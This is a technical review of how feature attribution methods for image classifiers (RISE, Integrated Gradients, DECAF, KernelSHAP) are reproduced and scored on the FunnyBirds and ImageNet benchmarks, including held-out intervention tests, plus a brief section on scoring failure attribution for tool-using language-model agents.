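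Running RISE with 512 masks under the native protocol and with 6,000 masks in the main comparison would show how much the number of masks matters. You's paper reports neither run. The main comparison probably used fewer masks to save computing time. RISE with 512 masks took 217 milliseconds per ImageNet image in You's measurements, so 6,000 masks would take about 2.5 seconds at the same rate. Hesse and colleagues estimated that running RISE on 2,500 FunnyBirds images would take about 50 hours on one high-end graphics card.

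Some indirect evidence suggests that 512 masks are adequate. Filling the hidden areas with noise instead of black lowered RISE's ImageNet score from 0.131 to 0.065 in the 2024 paper, and from 0.179 to 0.111 in You's run with 512 masks. The scores aren't comparable, because the first pair is for ResNet-50 and the second is an average over three networks, but the drops are almost the same size (0.066 and 0.068). If random error dominated You's run, the drops would be unlikely to match so closely.

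A similar pattern holds for Integrated Gradients. Hesse and colleagues found that a zero reference works better than noise on FunnyBirds but worse on ImageNet, and You's results show the same reversal. Such agreement is weaker evidence than a matching score, but it covers settings with no published score.

The preprint also includes methods that it doesn't check against any published score, including Input×Gradient, SmoothGrad and KernelSHAP. Input×Gradient would have been easy to check, because it needs one forward and one backward pass per image and the FunnyBirds paper gives its score on all three networks.

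### Settings that break a match

When scores don't match, the cause may be an unreported setting, such as where the final softmax layer is applied. Softmax turns a network's logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Some implementations include it in the network, while others put it in the training loss. Code that takes the gradient of the network's output will therefore compute attributions for a probability in the first case and a logit in the second, without any warning.

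Patches can rank differently depending on whether their importance is measured by the drop in the logit or the drop in the probability. Suppose a network has only two classes, dog and wolf. One patch of the image adds 3 to both logits, and another adds 1 to the dog logit only. Deleting the first patch lowers the dog logit by 3 but leaves the probability of "dog" unchanged, because both logits fall by the same amount. Deleting the second patch lowers the dog logit by only 1 but also lowers the probability, so the second patch ranks above the first only when importance is measured by probability.

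For gradient-based methods, the relation is

∂p/∂x = p × (∂z/∂x − Σⱼ pⱼ ∂zⱼ/∂x)

where z and p are the logit and probability of the class being explained, x is a pixel, and the sum runs over all classes j. The second term in the bracket is an average of all the logit gradients, weighted by probability. A probability gradient thus measures how much more a pixel does for this class than for the classes in general. When the network is nearly certain, the average is almost equal to the first term, and the whole gradient comes close to zero.

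FunnyBirds and IDSDS both score attributions against the drop in the logit, but attributions computed from probabilities explain a different quantity. This fits the results of Hesse and colleagues, who found that almost every method had a lower IDSDS when attributions were computed after softmax, on both VGG16 and ResNet-50. Methods that don't use gradients can involve the same choice, since RISE can average either logits or probabilities over its masks.

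The effects of other settings are easier to quantify. The last row of the following table gives You's average over three networks, and the other rows give Hesse and colleagues' results for ResNet-50. All scores are raw correlations on ImageNet.

| Change | Method | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network instead of fine-tuned | Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.342 |
| Ordinary network instead of fine-tuned | RISE | 0.131 | 0.192 |
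| Absolute values instead of signed | Integrated Gradients, noise reference | 0.255 | 0.125 |
| Absolute values instead of signed | Input×Gradient | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| 16 steps instead of 32 | Integrated Gradients | 0.242 | 0.238 |

A wrong setting can raise a score as well as lower it. Loading the ordinary network instead of the fine-tuned one raises Grad-CAM's score by 0.106, which would put it well ahead of Integrated Gradients, the leader on the fine-tuned network. Taking absolute values halves one method's score and raises another's. A score above the published one is therefore as much a failed match as a score below it.

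The size and direction of a gap can help identify its cause. If several methods are off in the way that the ordinary network would produce, the weights are the first thing to check. If only one method is off, the problem is more likely in that method's own settings. Rerunning several methods is therefore useful even when only one matters for the comparison.

### Conflicting published scores

Sometimes the published score is in doubt. The FunnyBirds paper gives RISE an SD of 0.56 on ResNet-50. A year later, Hesse and colleagues reran the test for comparison with IDSDS and listed RISE at 0.576. They don't mention the difference.

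| Method on ResNet-50 | SD in 2023 | SD in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.59 | 0.587 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 0.53 | 0.523 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.54 | 0.545 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.55 | 0.555 |
| RISE | 0.56 | 0.576 |

Except for RISE, the methods match their published scores to within about 0.005 after allowing for rounding, and most match exactly. Retraining the network would probably have changed the Integrated Gradients score by more than that, so the network seems to be the same one. RISE differs by at least 0.011. It is the only method in the table that uses random masks and has mask settings to choose, so the most likely explanation is a difference in the masks or the settings.

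You's rerun gave 0.558, which matches the 2023 score and differs from the 2024 score by 0.018. Whether the reproduction on ResNet-50 succeeded depends on which of these two published scores, both from the same research group, we treat as correct. The 2023 score is the better choice here, because You set out to repeat that experiment and the results on the other two networks also match it. Still, the gap between the published scores shows that a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 is not large for RISE on this network.

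SmoothGrad's scores vary much more. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* lists it at 0.709 on VGG16 and 0.780 on ViT-B/16. In You's preprint, its mean raw correlation on FunnyBirds is −0.045, or 0.478 on the 0–1 scale, which is slightly worse than a random ranking.

The preprint computes its scores on a different target, but that probably doesn't fully explain the discrepancy. For RISE, changing the target along with several other things lowered the raw correlation by less than 0.09. The two high SmoothGrad scores correspond to raw correlations of 0.42 and 0.56, so the drop would have to be several times as large to explain the discrepancy there.

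More probably, the two papers ran different procedures under one name. SmoothGrad users have to choose the amount of noise and the number of noisy copies, and they can also multiply the gradients by the pixel values, take absolute values or square them. Hesse and colleagues (2024) treat several of these variants as separate methods. When they combined SmoothGrad with Input×Gradient or Integrated Gradients and kept the signs, both versions scored 0.48 on the native FunnyBirds test with ResNet-50, close to You's result. With absolute values, they scored 0.54 and 0.53. None of these scores is near 0.7, though ResNet-50 scores tend to be lower on this test. Rerunning SmoothGrad under the native protocol on all three networks, and recording each of these choices, would probably resolve the conflict.

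### Reproducing scores for agent failures

Similar problems arise in a newer kind of attribution, where a method reads a record of an AI agent's actions and names the step at which the run went wrong. An agent here is a language model that uses tools, for example to change a flight booking. The benchmark labels that step in each failed run, and a method's accuracy is the share of runs in which it names the labelled step.

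Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, ran a published method using its official implementation. On the protocol that reproduces the method's reported accuracy, it scored 0.151, while a rule that always names the first step, without using the record, scored 0.159. The benchmark split, part of the Who&When collection, has 126 runs, so the method was right in 19 and the rule in 20. The reproduction succeeded, but it also showed that the method did no better than the rule.

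Parsing adds another source of error in this field, because software has to extract actions and answers from text that a language model wrote. Naagarajan and Streif report that their program for splitting records into steps at first recognised only one of the two tool-call formats and labelled every tool call as a reply to the user. They fixed the program, reprocessed all the runs and compared 654 tool results with the logs of the simulated environment. An attribution method given the faulty records would have scored badly even if its own code were correct.

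Matching a published score also requires the exact prompt. Naagarajan and Streif asked a language model, Mistral-Small-24B, to name the decisive step in failed runs from an airline booking task. In most of these failures the agent gave up, and the benchmark's convention is to label the point where it did so as the decisive step. When the researchers told the model about this convention, its accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.85 on one set of runs and from 0.05 to 0.31 on another.

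Small changes in the evaluation can also keep a reimplementation from matching the published score. Naagarajan and Streif built a detector that flags failed runs by measuring how far the agent's internal activations are from those in successful runs. They report its AUROC, the probability that a random failed run gets a higher score than a random successful one, where 0.5 is chance. On 165 runs, the AUROC was 0.842 when the reference included the successful run being scored, and 0.781 when they left that run out. The second figure is fairer. Both describe the same detector on the same data, but a reader could easily mistake one for a failed reproduction of the other.

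Some reimplemented methods can't be checked against a published score. Naagarajan and Streif reimplemented two earlier types of detector, one that looks for repeated actions and one that looks for unusual sequences of tools. The original papers don't give the thresholds at which these detectors raise an alarm, so Naagarajan and Streif used AUROC, which needs no threshold. They point out that this is the most favourable way to score the detectors. There is no published score on the same data to match, so we can't tell how closely the new versions follow the originals.

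Agent benchmarks may also depend on a second language model that plays the customer. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced GPT-4o in this role with a smaller open model, the AUROC of a detector based on the conversation text fell from 0.805 to 0.547, close to chance, while that of a detector based on internal activations rose from 0.781 to 0.810. The customer model is easy to overlook because it is part of neither the agent nor the detector. Rerunning the text-based detector with a different customer model could give a result near chance even if the detector code had no errors.

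## Testing attributions on interventions they were not computed from

A held-out transfer test checks whether an attribution map that ranks parts correctly under one intervention also does so under another. For example, a map may correctly rank a bird's parts by how far the logit falls when the renderer leaves each one out, but the same ranking may be wrong when each part is covered instead, because a network can react differently to a covered beak and a missing one.

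### What a researcher can hold out

In most of machine learning, "held out" refers to data that a model didn't see in training. An attribution benchmark can hold out images, but also an architecture, a dataset or an intervention operator. A good score on held-out images doesn't show that an attribution still works with a new operator.

Holding out images matters least here because methods such as Integrated Gradients and RISE have no parameters to fit. New images mainly protect against settings tuned on the test set.

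Holding out an architecture tests whether a finding depends on one type of network. *You* does this with ImageNet-9, a set of photographs with swapped backgrounds. It trains a classifier to recognise types of model behaviour from the explanations of all but one family of networks, then tests it on the remaining family.

Going from FunnyBirds to ImageNet changes the images and the network weights, and replaces five rendered parts with 16 grey patches. If a method's score also changes, we can't tell which of these differences caused it.

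Holding out the operator can be much cleaner, because the network, the image and the part all stay the same and only the method of removing the part changes. This test needs a second set of measured effects but no new attribution maps. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* splits a faithfulness measure into the comparisons it makes, the rule for judging each comparison, and the rule for combining the judgements. In these terms, a new operator changes only the comparisons.

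Some attribution methods remove features to compute attributions, and researchers also remove features to evaluate them, so the removal strategy can affect both steps. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Bluecher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) studies tests that remove pixels in order of importance. Rankings from these tests can disagree when the removal strategy changes. Bluecher and colleagues report consistent rankings over 40 strategies once they break the link between the score and the strategy.

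### Changing only the operator in language models

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) isolates the effect of the operator, though on text instead of images. An attribution method picks the most important 20% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text. The experiment then either deletes the other tokens or replaces them with tokens from other examples, and measures how much of the model's original prediction remains. It repeats this with 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the share of random selections that the attribution beats, so 50% is chance.

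Testing seven language models on four English datasets gave 28 comparisons for attributions based on the models' attention weights. In five of these comparisons, switching the operator moved the win rate across 55%, the threshold Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence.

The largest gap was for Llama-3.2 on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. The win rate of attention-based attributions fell from 86.4% with deletion to 42.6% with replacement, while gradient-based attributions scored between 83% and 84% with both operators. The model, texts and attributions were the same in both tests, so changing the operator was enough to reverse the ranking of the two methods.

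Most gaps were much smaller, with a median of 1.7 percentage points on short texts. On long film reviews the direction usually reversed, and the figure for the same Llama model rose from 71.3% with deletion to 91.8% with replacement. Basu and Chakraborty suspect that deleting most of a long review damages it badly, while replacement at least preserves its length. They recommend reporting both operators and treating the gap as a measure of uncertainty.

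### How DECAF works

DECAF stands for "decomposition of evidence, contradiction, and fragility". To measure how much the beak matters in a picture of a bird, it uses two versions of the picture, one complete and one without the beak. Both start from the same uninformative image, such as a heavy blur, and gradually become clear. At each stage, DECAF runs the network on both versions and records the difference in output.

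The difference at the last stage, when both pictures are fully visible, is the endpoint effect. Endpoint M is its absolute size:

Mₖ = |q(x) − q(x without part k)|

where q is the network's score for the class. M ignores everything that happened on the way. DECAF uses the endpoint effect to sort the earlier differences into three kinds:

- A difference in the same direction as the endpoint effect counts as evidence.
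- A difference in the opposite direction counts as contradiction.
- If the endpoint effect is smaller than a chosen threshold, all the differences count as fragility.

DECAF then averages each kind over the stages. When You uses it as an attribution method, the evidence alone ranks the parts.

The following invented example has five stages and a threshold of 0.1. The difference at the first stage is always zero because both versions are still the same image. The average is trapezoidal, so the first and last stages have half the weight of the others.

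| Part | 25% revealed | 50% | 75% | 100% | Endpoint M | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.05 |
| Wings | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.55 |
| Tail | −0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.45 |
| Eyes | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |

The beak ranks first by M, but the wings rank first by evidence because they already mattered when the picture was still unclear. The network also reacted to the eyes early, but their endpoint effect is below the threshold, so DECAF counts that reaction as fragility and gives the eyes no evidence.

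You tests DECAF-3, DECAF-5 and DECAF-9, which have three, five and nine stages. Each stage requires one run of the network for the complete bird and one for each part, so for a bird with five parts, DECAF-9 takes 54 runs and M takes six. Neither method requires the network's gradients.

### The held-out FunnyBirds test

DECAF and M both use the renderer's part removals to compute their scores. You evaluates them by inpainting the same parts or covering them with background texture. The inpainting uses Telea's 2004 algorithm, which fills a region from its edge inwards. You reports one combined score for both operators, so we can't tell whether a method did well on both or only one.

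The test includes only images that the network classifies correctly and that every method has scored, so no method gets an easier set of images. The score is the mean raw Spearman correlation, with the three networks weighted equally.

The confidence intervals come from a bootstrap, which draws a new set of images at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval.

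When comparing two methods, the bootstrap uses the same draws for both. An image that is hard for one method is often hard for the other, so sharing draws removes much of the variation in the difference. The interval for the difference between DECAF-9 and M is 0.032 wide. From their separate intervals, we estimate that independent draws would have given a width of about 0.055.

These intervals reflect uncertainty from the choice of images but not from the training of the networks. When Hesse and colleagues retrained networks, native scores shifted by up to about 0.06 on the raw scale, though some of this shift would probably cancel out when comparing two methods on the same network. The experiments in You use one trained network per architecture, so they can't show how much would cancel.

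### Native and held-out scores side by side

The table shows mean raw correlations over the three architectures. The native scores for Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient are converted from the published ones, and the rest are You's.

| Method | Native target | Held-out target | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint M | 0.913 | 0.324 | −0.589 |
| DECAF-9 | 0.789 | 0.406 | −0.383 |
| DECAF-3 | 0.773 | 0.372 | −0.401 |
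| RISE | 0.381 (6,000 masks) | 0.302 (512 masks) | −0.079 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.27 | 0.271 | about 0 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.07 | 0.019 | about −0.05 |

M scores well above DECAF on the native target but below it on the held-out one. You concludes that the endpoint is the best guide to its own intervention, and that the intermediate stages help when the attribution must transfer to a different intervention.

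M measures nearly the same thing as the target, so we would expect its native score to be high, perhaps even a perfect 1. The score is 1.000 on VGG16 and 0.983 on ViT-B/16, but only 0.757 on ResNet-50.

The most likely reason is that M discards the sign of the change. Removing a part sometimes raises the logit, and the benchmark ranks such parts as the least important. Suppose removing each of an image's five parts in turn lowers the logit by 4, 2.5, 1.2 and 0.9 and raises it by 3. The benchmark ranks the last part fifth, but M ranks it second, which reduces the correlation for the image to 0.4. Such rises must be fairly common on ResNet-50. DECAF has the same weakness, since its evidence doesn't distinguish parts that raise the logit from parts that lower it.

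M's scores on VGG16 also show that removing a part and painting over it produce quite different rankings of the same parts in the same picture. M's ranking there is practically identical to the native target, so its held-out score of 0.306 is in effect the correlation between the native and held-out targets. An attribution method that was perfect under the native protocol would score about 0.31 on the held-out test. On ViT-B/16, where M is almost as close to the native target, its held-out score is 0.277.

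Most of the drop in M's score seems to come from losing its match with the target. A noisier target would lower every score, but Integrated Gradients, which never uses rendered removals, scores the same on both targets, and RISE loses only 0.079. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the native scores for Integrated Gradients come from a different run that may have used another number of steps.

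### How mixing the scales misleads

When the operator changes, RISE's raw score falls by about a fifth, from 0.381 for single deletion to 0.302 on the held-out test. The published single-deletion scores for RISE average 0.69, but they are rescaled so that chance is 0.5. Comparing them directly with the raw held-out score would make the drop look like more than half.

Mixing the scales can also make DECAF look bad. Its best held-out score, 0.406, is lower than the published average of 0.53 for Input×Gradient, even though that average is barely better than chance.

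The same mistake can make a gap look smaller. DECAF-9 leads RISE by about 0.4 on a common scale, but the lead seems to be about 0.1 when DECAF-9's raw correlation of 0.789 on the native target is compared with the published 0.69 for RISE.

### Where DECAF gains over endpoint M

On the held-out FunnyBirds test, DECAF-9 beats M by 0.083 on average (95% interval 0.067 to 0.099). The gain varies a lot between networks. The last two columns of this table use whichever version of DECAF scored highest on each network.

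| Network | M, held-out | DECAF-9, held-out | Best gain, FunnyBirds | Best gain, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.388 | 0.451 | +0.064 | +0.002 |
| VGG16 | 0.306 | 0.293 | −0.008 | −0.027 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.277 | 0.475 | +0.197 | +0.047 |

ViT-B/16 accounts for about four fifths of the average gain. On the other two networks, DECAF-9 is ahead by 0.025 on average. Picking the best version after seeing the scores also slightly inflates DECAF's scores. On VGG16 the best version is DECAF-5, and DECAF-9 trails M by 0.013. You describes the pattern as empirical and doesn't claim that it holds for these architectures in general.

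With only one network of each type, we can't tell whether vision transformers in general benefit more from the intermediate stages or just this one does. Training several copies of each network would help answer this.

On ImageNet, DECAF-9 beats M by only 0.007 on average, and DECAF-3 and DECAF-5 score lower than M. On the full set of 50,000 images, DECAF-5 is again lower, by 0.0075. DECAF and M both delete the same patches in the same way as the benchmark, so this isn't a held-out test of the operator, and M already measures the target apart from the sign. We can therefore learn little about transfer from the small gain. It fits You's view that the intermediate stages add little when the evaluation repeats the intervention behind the attribution.

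The intermediate stages could plausibly help with a new operator. In a clear picture, a bird's tail may be enough to identify the bird, so removing the beak changes little. The beak may matter more when the picture is only half revealed, because the tail is harder to recognise. DECAF can therefore detect parts that M misses because another part can replace them. If inpainting one part also makes the others harder for the network to recognise, these replaceable parts would matter in the held-out test too.

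Half-revealed birds and inpainted birds are both unusual images. DECAF may therefore predict the effects of inpainting better because it already draws on the network's behavior on unusual inputs, not because it better measures what the network uses on normal ones. The published scores don't distinguish between these two explanations.

### A held-out test on photographs

You also ran a held-out test of fragility on ImageNet-9, where the endpoint effect comes from replacing a photograph's background. The test selects pairs of images whose endpoint effect is below 0.02 and applies ten other changes to the background: blur, noise, pixelation, a colour shift and shuffled patches, each at two strengths. A pair counts as sensitive if any of them changes the predicted class or shifts the probability of the true class by at least 0.20.

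Fragility identifies the sensitive pairs with an AUROC of 0.878, where 0.5 is chance. The total response (the sum of evidence, contradiction and fragility) has an AUROC of 0.433. According to the preprint, the comparison includes only pairs with an endpoint effect below 0.02. But DECAF counts the entire response of such pairs as fragility, so the two quantities are equal for these pairs and should have the same AUROC.

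The most likely explanation is that the scores cover all pairs. Fragility is zero by definition whenever the endpoint effect reaches the threshold, and none of those pairs can count as sensitive. Much of the high AUROC would then come from the threshold. M's AUROC of 0.316 fits this explanation, because every sensitive pair has a small M by definition. Until somebody recalculates the scores on the restricted set, this test is weak evidence that the intermediate stages predict reactions to new interventions.

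### What else changed in the FunnyBirds comparison

RISE's lower held-out score may also come from the smaller number of masks or the slightly different images. The images can't explain much, because at most 16 of the 1,500 image-network combinations are missing from the held-out test. Even if RISE had ranked the parts perfectly in all 16, leaving them out would lower its average by only about 0.005.

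The number of masks could matter more. Using only 512 masks adds noise that could account for anything from almost none to all of the 0.079 fall, so we can't say how much the new operators affect RISE.

M and DECAF have no random masks, so their large losses must come mainly from the new operators. It's less clear what the operators changed.

The training images for FunnyBirds networks include birds without beaks, but not birds with a smear or a patch of texture where the beak should be. Inpainting may leave such an artifact when it removes a beak. The logit may then fall because the beak is gone, because the artifact is unlike the training images, or because it resembles another species' beak. Rendering the bird without a beak avoids this problem.

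*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful only if it predicts the effects of a set of interventions and the model was trained on, or regularised for, the altered inputs. For FunnyBirds networks, rendered removals meet the second condition but inpainting doesn't, so the held-out interventions shouldn't count under this definition.

Inpainting is better regarded in other settings. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) used the Telea method when removing pixels, to limit uncontrolled behaviour of the classifier on unnatural images. An inpainted region is probably less disruptive than a black one for a network trained only on images without missing parts. But FunnyBirds networks are trained on images that include birds with missing parts, so inpainting probably disrupts them more than the native removal does.

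Whether this counts against the test depends on its purpose. Rendered removals are the better choice for finding which parts the network uses on normal birds, but there is good reason to use unfamiliar images when predicting what happens if mud covers a beak. Basu and Chakraborty similarly argue that an audit of a language model should test the model as deployed, and that adapting it to altered inputs first answers a different question.

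Part size is another possible confound. Inpainting a large wing leaves a larger smear than inpainting a small eye, so it may lower the logit more regardless of which parts the network uses. Summing the attribution inside each part also tends to favour large parts. If the held-out test uses the FunnyBirds summing rule, size alone could produce some of the agreement between the attributions and the target. This might be why Integrated Gradients scores no lower on the new target.

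### DECAF's access to the parts

DECAF has an advantage over the pixel-based methods even when the operator is new, because it uses the definitions of the five parts and images of the bird rendered with each one removed in turn. RISE and Integrated Gradients only produce pixel values, which the evaluator then has to convert into part scores.

Some of DECAF's lead over RISE and Integrated Gradients probably comes from its access to the renderer. M also has this access, and it scores higher on the held-out interventions (0.324) than RISE (0.302) and Integrated Gradients (0.271), even though it runs the network only six times and ignores the intermediate stages. However, its interval overlaps with the one for RISE.

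Such access doesn't exist for photographs, where a user might at best have an outline of the beak and could use it to black out or inpaint the beak. Comparing DECAF with M is fairer than comparing it with RISE, because M also uses the renderer.

The test, its operators and the number of masks for RISE also come from the paper that proposed DECAF, the winning method. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* argues that such choices aren't neutral. The DECAF paper does report results that don't favour its method, including the loss on VGG16 and the native scores on which M is ahead. A stronger test would have an independent group choose the operators and settings before anyone had seen the scores.

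### Control runs that would isolate the operator

Several additional runs would show how much of each result comes from the operator. All of them should use the same images and networks.

| Run | What it would show |
|---|---|
| RISE with 512 masks on the native target | Effect of the number of masks |
| RISE with 6,000 masks on the held-out target | Effect of the operator with the published settings |
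| Separate scores for inpainting and texture | Whether the result depends on one of the two |
| Inpainting a background area as large as each part | How much the network reacts to the smear itself |
| Networks fine-tuned on inpainted and textured birds | Effect of unfamiliar images |
| Ranking the parts by area alone | Effect of part size |
| DECAF with blacked-out parts instead of rendered removals | Value of access to the renderer |

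The two RISE runs may need almost no computing, because the attributions for both numbers of masks and the measured effects of both kinds of intervention already exist. If the attribution maps were saved, only the missing correlations remain to be calculated. If RISE with 512 masks scored about 0.30 on the native target, the number of masks would explain the whole drop. A score near 0.38 would mean that the new operators caused it.

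Fine-tuning the networks on inpainted birds would take longer, but it would address the most serious doubt about DECAF's gain, which is that it may come from predicting how the networks react to strange images. That explanation would be very unlikely if DECAF still beat M by about 0.08 after fine-tuning, and would become much more likely if the gain disappeared.

Computing M with inpainting and scoring it against the texture operator would also show how well the two held-out operators agree. A correlation of around 0.3 would mean that the ranking of a bird's parts changes with almost any new way of hiding them. A much higher correlation would suggest that the two operators share something that rendered removal lacks, such as leaving visible traces in the picture.

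## Why one method scores differently on different targets

Two correctly implemented attribution methods can rank the parts of an image differently because they estimate different quantities. A method tends to score well when its quantity is close to the benchmark's target, and can score badly otherwise, even if it computes its own quantity exactly.

### What each method estimates

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 existing methods by three choices: how the method removes features, which model behaviour it examines, and how it summarises each feature's influence. In this classification, Occlusion and RISE both replace features with zeros and examine the prediction, so they differ only in the summary. Occlusion removes one feature at a time, while RISE averages the predictions for images that include the feature.

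A single-deletion benchmark involves the same three choices. IDSDS removes one patch at a time, replaces it with zeros and measures the logit. Occlusion with these settings on the same 16 patches would score a perfect 1, because it would recompute the target.

To compare the summaries, let f(S) be the output when only the parts in S are visible, and let N be the set of all n parts. The single-deletion effect of part i is

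Dᵢ = f(N) − f(N without i)

The Shapley value, which KernelSHAP estimates, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. The factor in front is the share of all orderings in which exactly the parts in S come before i. Small, medium and large sets have equal total weight.

RISE estimates the expected output given that part i stays visible:

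Rᵢ = E[ f(S) | i is in S ]

Here S is a random set in which each part stays with probability p. RISE uses pixel masks, but this formula uses whole parts for simplicity. Ranking parts by Rᵢ gives the same order as ranking them by how much they add, on average, to a random selection of the other parts.

Integrated Gradients uses partly faded images instead of sets of visible parts. For an image x and a reference image x′, the attribution of pixel i is

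IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The four quantities therefore measure a part's effect in different surroundings. Single deletion measures it with everything else visible, while RISE with p = 0.1, the setting that matches the published FunnyBirds scores, measures it with nearly everything else hidden.

### A bird with three parts

Suppose a network gives a bird a score of 6 when only its beak is visible, 4 when only its tail is visible, and 7 when both are. Visible wings always add 2, and a bird with no visible parts scores 0. The beak and the tail are partly redundant, since together they add 7, less than the sum of their separate scores, 10.

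The complete bird scores 9. It scores 6 without the beak, 8 without the tail and 7 without the wings, so the single-deletion effects are 3, 1 and 2. The beak adds 6 if it comes before the tail and 3 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is the average, 4.5. The tail adds 4 if it comes before the beak and 1 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is 2.5. The wings add 2 in every order, so their Shapley value is 2.

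| Part | Single deletion | Shapley value | RISE, p = 0.1 | RISE, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 3 | 4.5 | 6.30 | 8.70 |
| Tail | 1 | 2.5 | 4.50 | 8.50 |
| Wings | 2 | 2 | 2.97 | 8.57 |

Single deletion ranks the wings above the tail, but the Shapley values reverse that order. A single-deletion benchmark would therefore give the Shapley values a correlation of only 0.5, even though all the numbers are exact.

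RISE agrees with the Shapley ranking at p = 0.1 and with the single-deletion ranking at p = 0.9. The tail adds 1 when the beak is visible and 4 when it isn't, so its average effect is 4 − 3p. This is larger than the wings' effect of 2 when p is below 2/3. Changing p changes the quantity RISE estimates, so adding more masks would not make the two rankings agree.

These eight on-off images don't determine the result for Integrated Gradients. Let b, t and w be the brightness of the beak, tail and wings, from 0 to 1, and consider two networks:

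- Network A computes 6b + 4t − 3bt + 2w.
- Network B computes the larger of 6b and 4t, plus bt + 2w.

Both networks give the scores above whenever every part is either fully visible or absent. But Integrated Gradients with a black reference gives the beak, tail and wings 4.5, 2.5 and 2 on network A, and 6.5, 0.5 and 2 on network B. In network B the beak outweighs the tail at every brightness, so the tail receives almost no credit. A single-deletion test would give the method 0.5 on network A and 1 on network B, although deleting the same part has the same effect on both networks.

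### KernelSHAP on two targets

Target alignment is the degree to which a method computes, or directly queries, the quantity that a benchmark scores it against. The paper *You* uses it to explain the results of KernelSHAP, which ran with 512 altered versions of each picture.

| Method | IDSDS | Held-out FunnyBirds |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.447 | 0.299 |
| DECAF-9 | 0.379 | 0.406 |
| Endpoint M | 0.371 | 0.324 |
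| DeepLIFT | 0.341 | 0.197 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero reference | 0.242 | 0.271 |
| RISE | 0.179 | 0.302 |

KernelSHAP has the highest score on IDSDS, where it deletes the same patches as the benchmark. On FunnyBirds, which tests it on held-out interventions, it scores below M and about the same as RISE.

Alignment probably explains some of this change, but the two columns also differ in their images, their networks' weights and the number of parts. DeepLIFT deletes nothing. It compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference image and passes the differences back to the pixels. Yet its score falls by 0.144, almost as much as KernelSHAP's 0.148, so the size of KernelSHAP's fall is by itself weak evidence that alignment caused it.

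KernelSHAP also scores far from perfectly on IDSDS. If it draws its subsets at random with the standard weights, about a sixth of the 512 images lack exactly one patch, and these images cover nearly every deletion in the target. But KernelSHAP combines them with images that lack many patches to estimate Shapley values, which differ from the single-deletion effects in the target.

### How discarding the sign lowers a score

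Endpoint M shows how much the summary can affect a score. On IDSDS, it differs from the target only because it discards the sign, so it would score 1 if it kept the sign.

Suppose deleting four patches in turn lowers the logit by 3, −2, 1 and −4, where a negative fall is a rise.

| Patch | Fall in logit | Rank | Absolute value | Rank | Rank difference, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
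| B | −2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| D | −4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 14, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 14 / (4 × 15) = −0.4. Patch D contributes 9 of that 14, because the target ranks it last and M ranks it first.

The loss depends on how often deletions raise the output. If a share q of deletions do, and the sign of a deletion's effect is unrelated to its size, the expected correlation between the absolute and signed effects is 1 − 2q. This formula gives a rough estimate of q for each network in You's ImageNet results.

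| Network | M on IDSDS | Estimated share of deletions that raise the logit |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.671 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.384 | 31% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.058 | 47% |

The true shares are probably higher, because large effects are more likely than small ones to be decreases. On ViT-B/16, deleting a patch seems to raise the logit about as often as it lowers it.

One possible reason is that this network is robust to a missing patch, which would leave many effects small and their signs close to random. This fits the 2024 paper by Hesse and colleagues, in which deleting the most damaging patch lowers accuracy by 18 percentage points for the fine-tuned ViT-B/16, 23 for ResNet-50 and 26 for VGG16. The architecture alone doesn't explain the result, though, since M scores 0.983 on ViT-B/16 under the native FunnyBirds protocol.

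Methods that keep the sign can beat M on ViT-B/16 without deleting anything. In the run on the full ImageNet validation set, which also counts only correctly classified images, M scores 0.062, DECAF-5 scores 0.089, and the two versions of Integrated Gradients score 0.125 and 0.137. On VGG16, where rises are less common, M leads the better version of Integrated Gradients by 0.18.

An attribution can avoid this problem without negative values. When RISE averages probabilities, all its values are positive, but a patch that lowers the class probability still gets a lower value than one that raises it.

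### Whether KernelSHAP has more information than DECAF

*You* lists KernelSHAP separately from the other methods in the main comparison, on the grounds that querying the benchmark's deletions gives it information about the target that DECAF lacks. This is incorrect for IDSDS, where DECAF's last stage uses the benchmark's own patch deletions and so measures all 16 effects in the target exactly, although the evidence it reports is never negative.

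KernelSHAP's lead of 0.068 over DECAF is more likely to come from keeping the sign of each patch's effect than from having outputs for images with several patches missing. DECAF has the effects but ranks a patch that strongly hurts the class near the top. It lacks the outputs, but they are unlikely to explain the lead because the target doesn't involve such images.

A signed version of DECAF would test this. It would multiply each patch's evidence by the sign of its endpoint effect, which requires no further runs of the network. If the signed version scored well above 0.447, the sign would be enough to explain KernelSHAP's lead. KernelSHAP's scores on the individual networks would also help, since an advantage due to the sign should be small on VGG16 and large on ViT-B/16.

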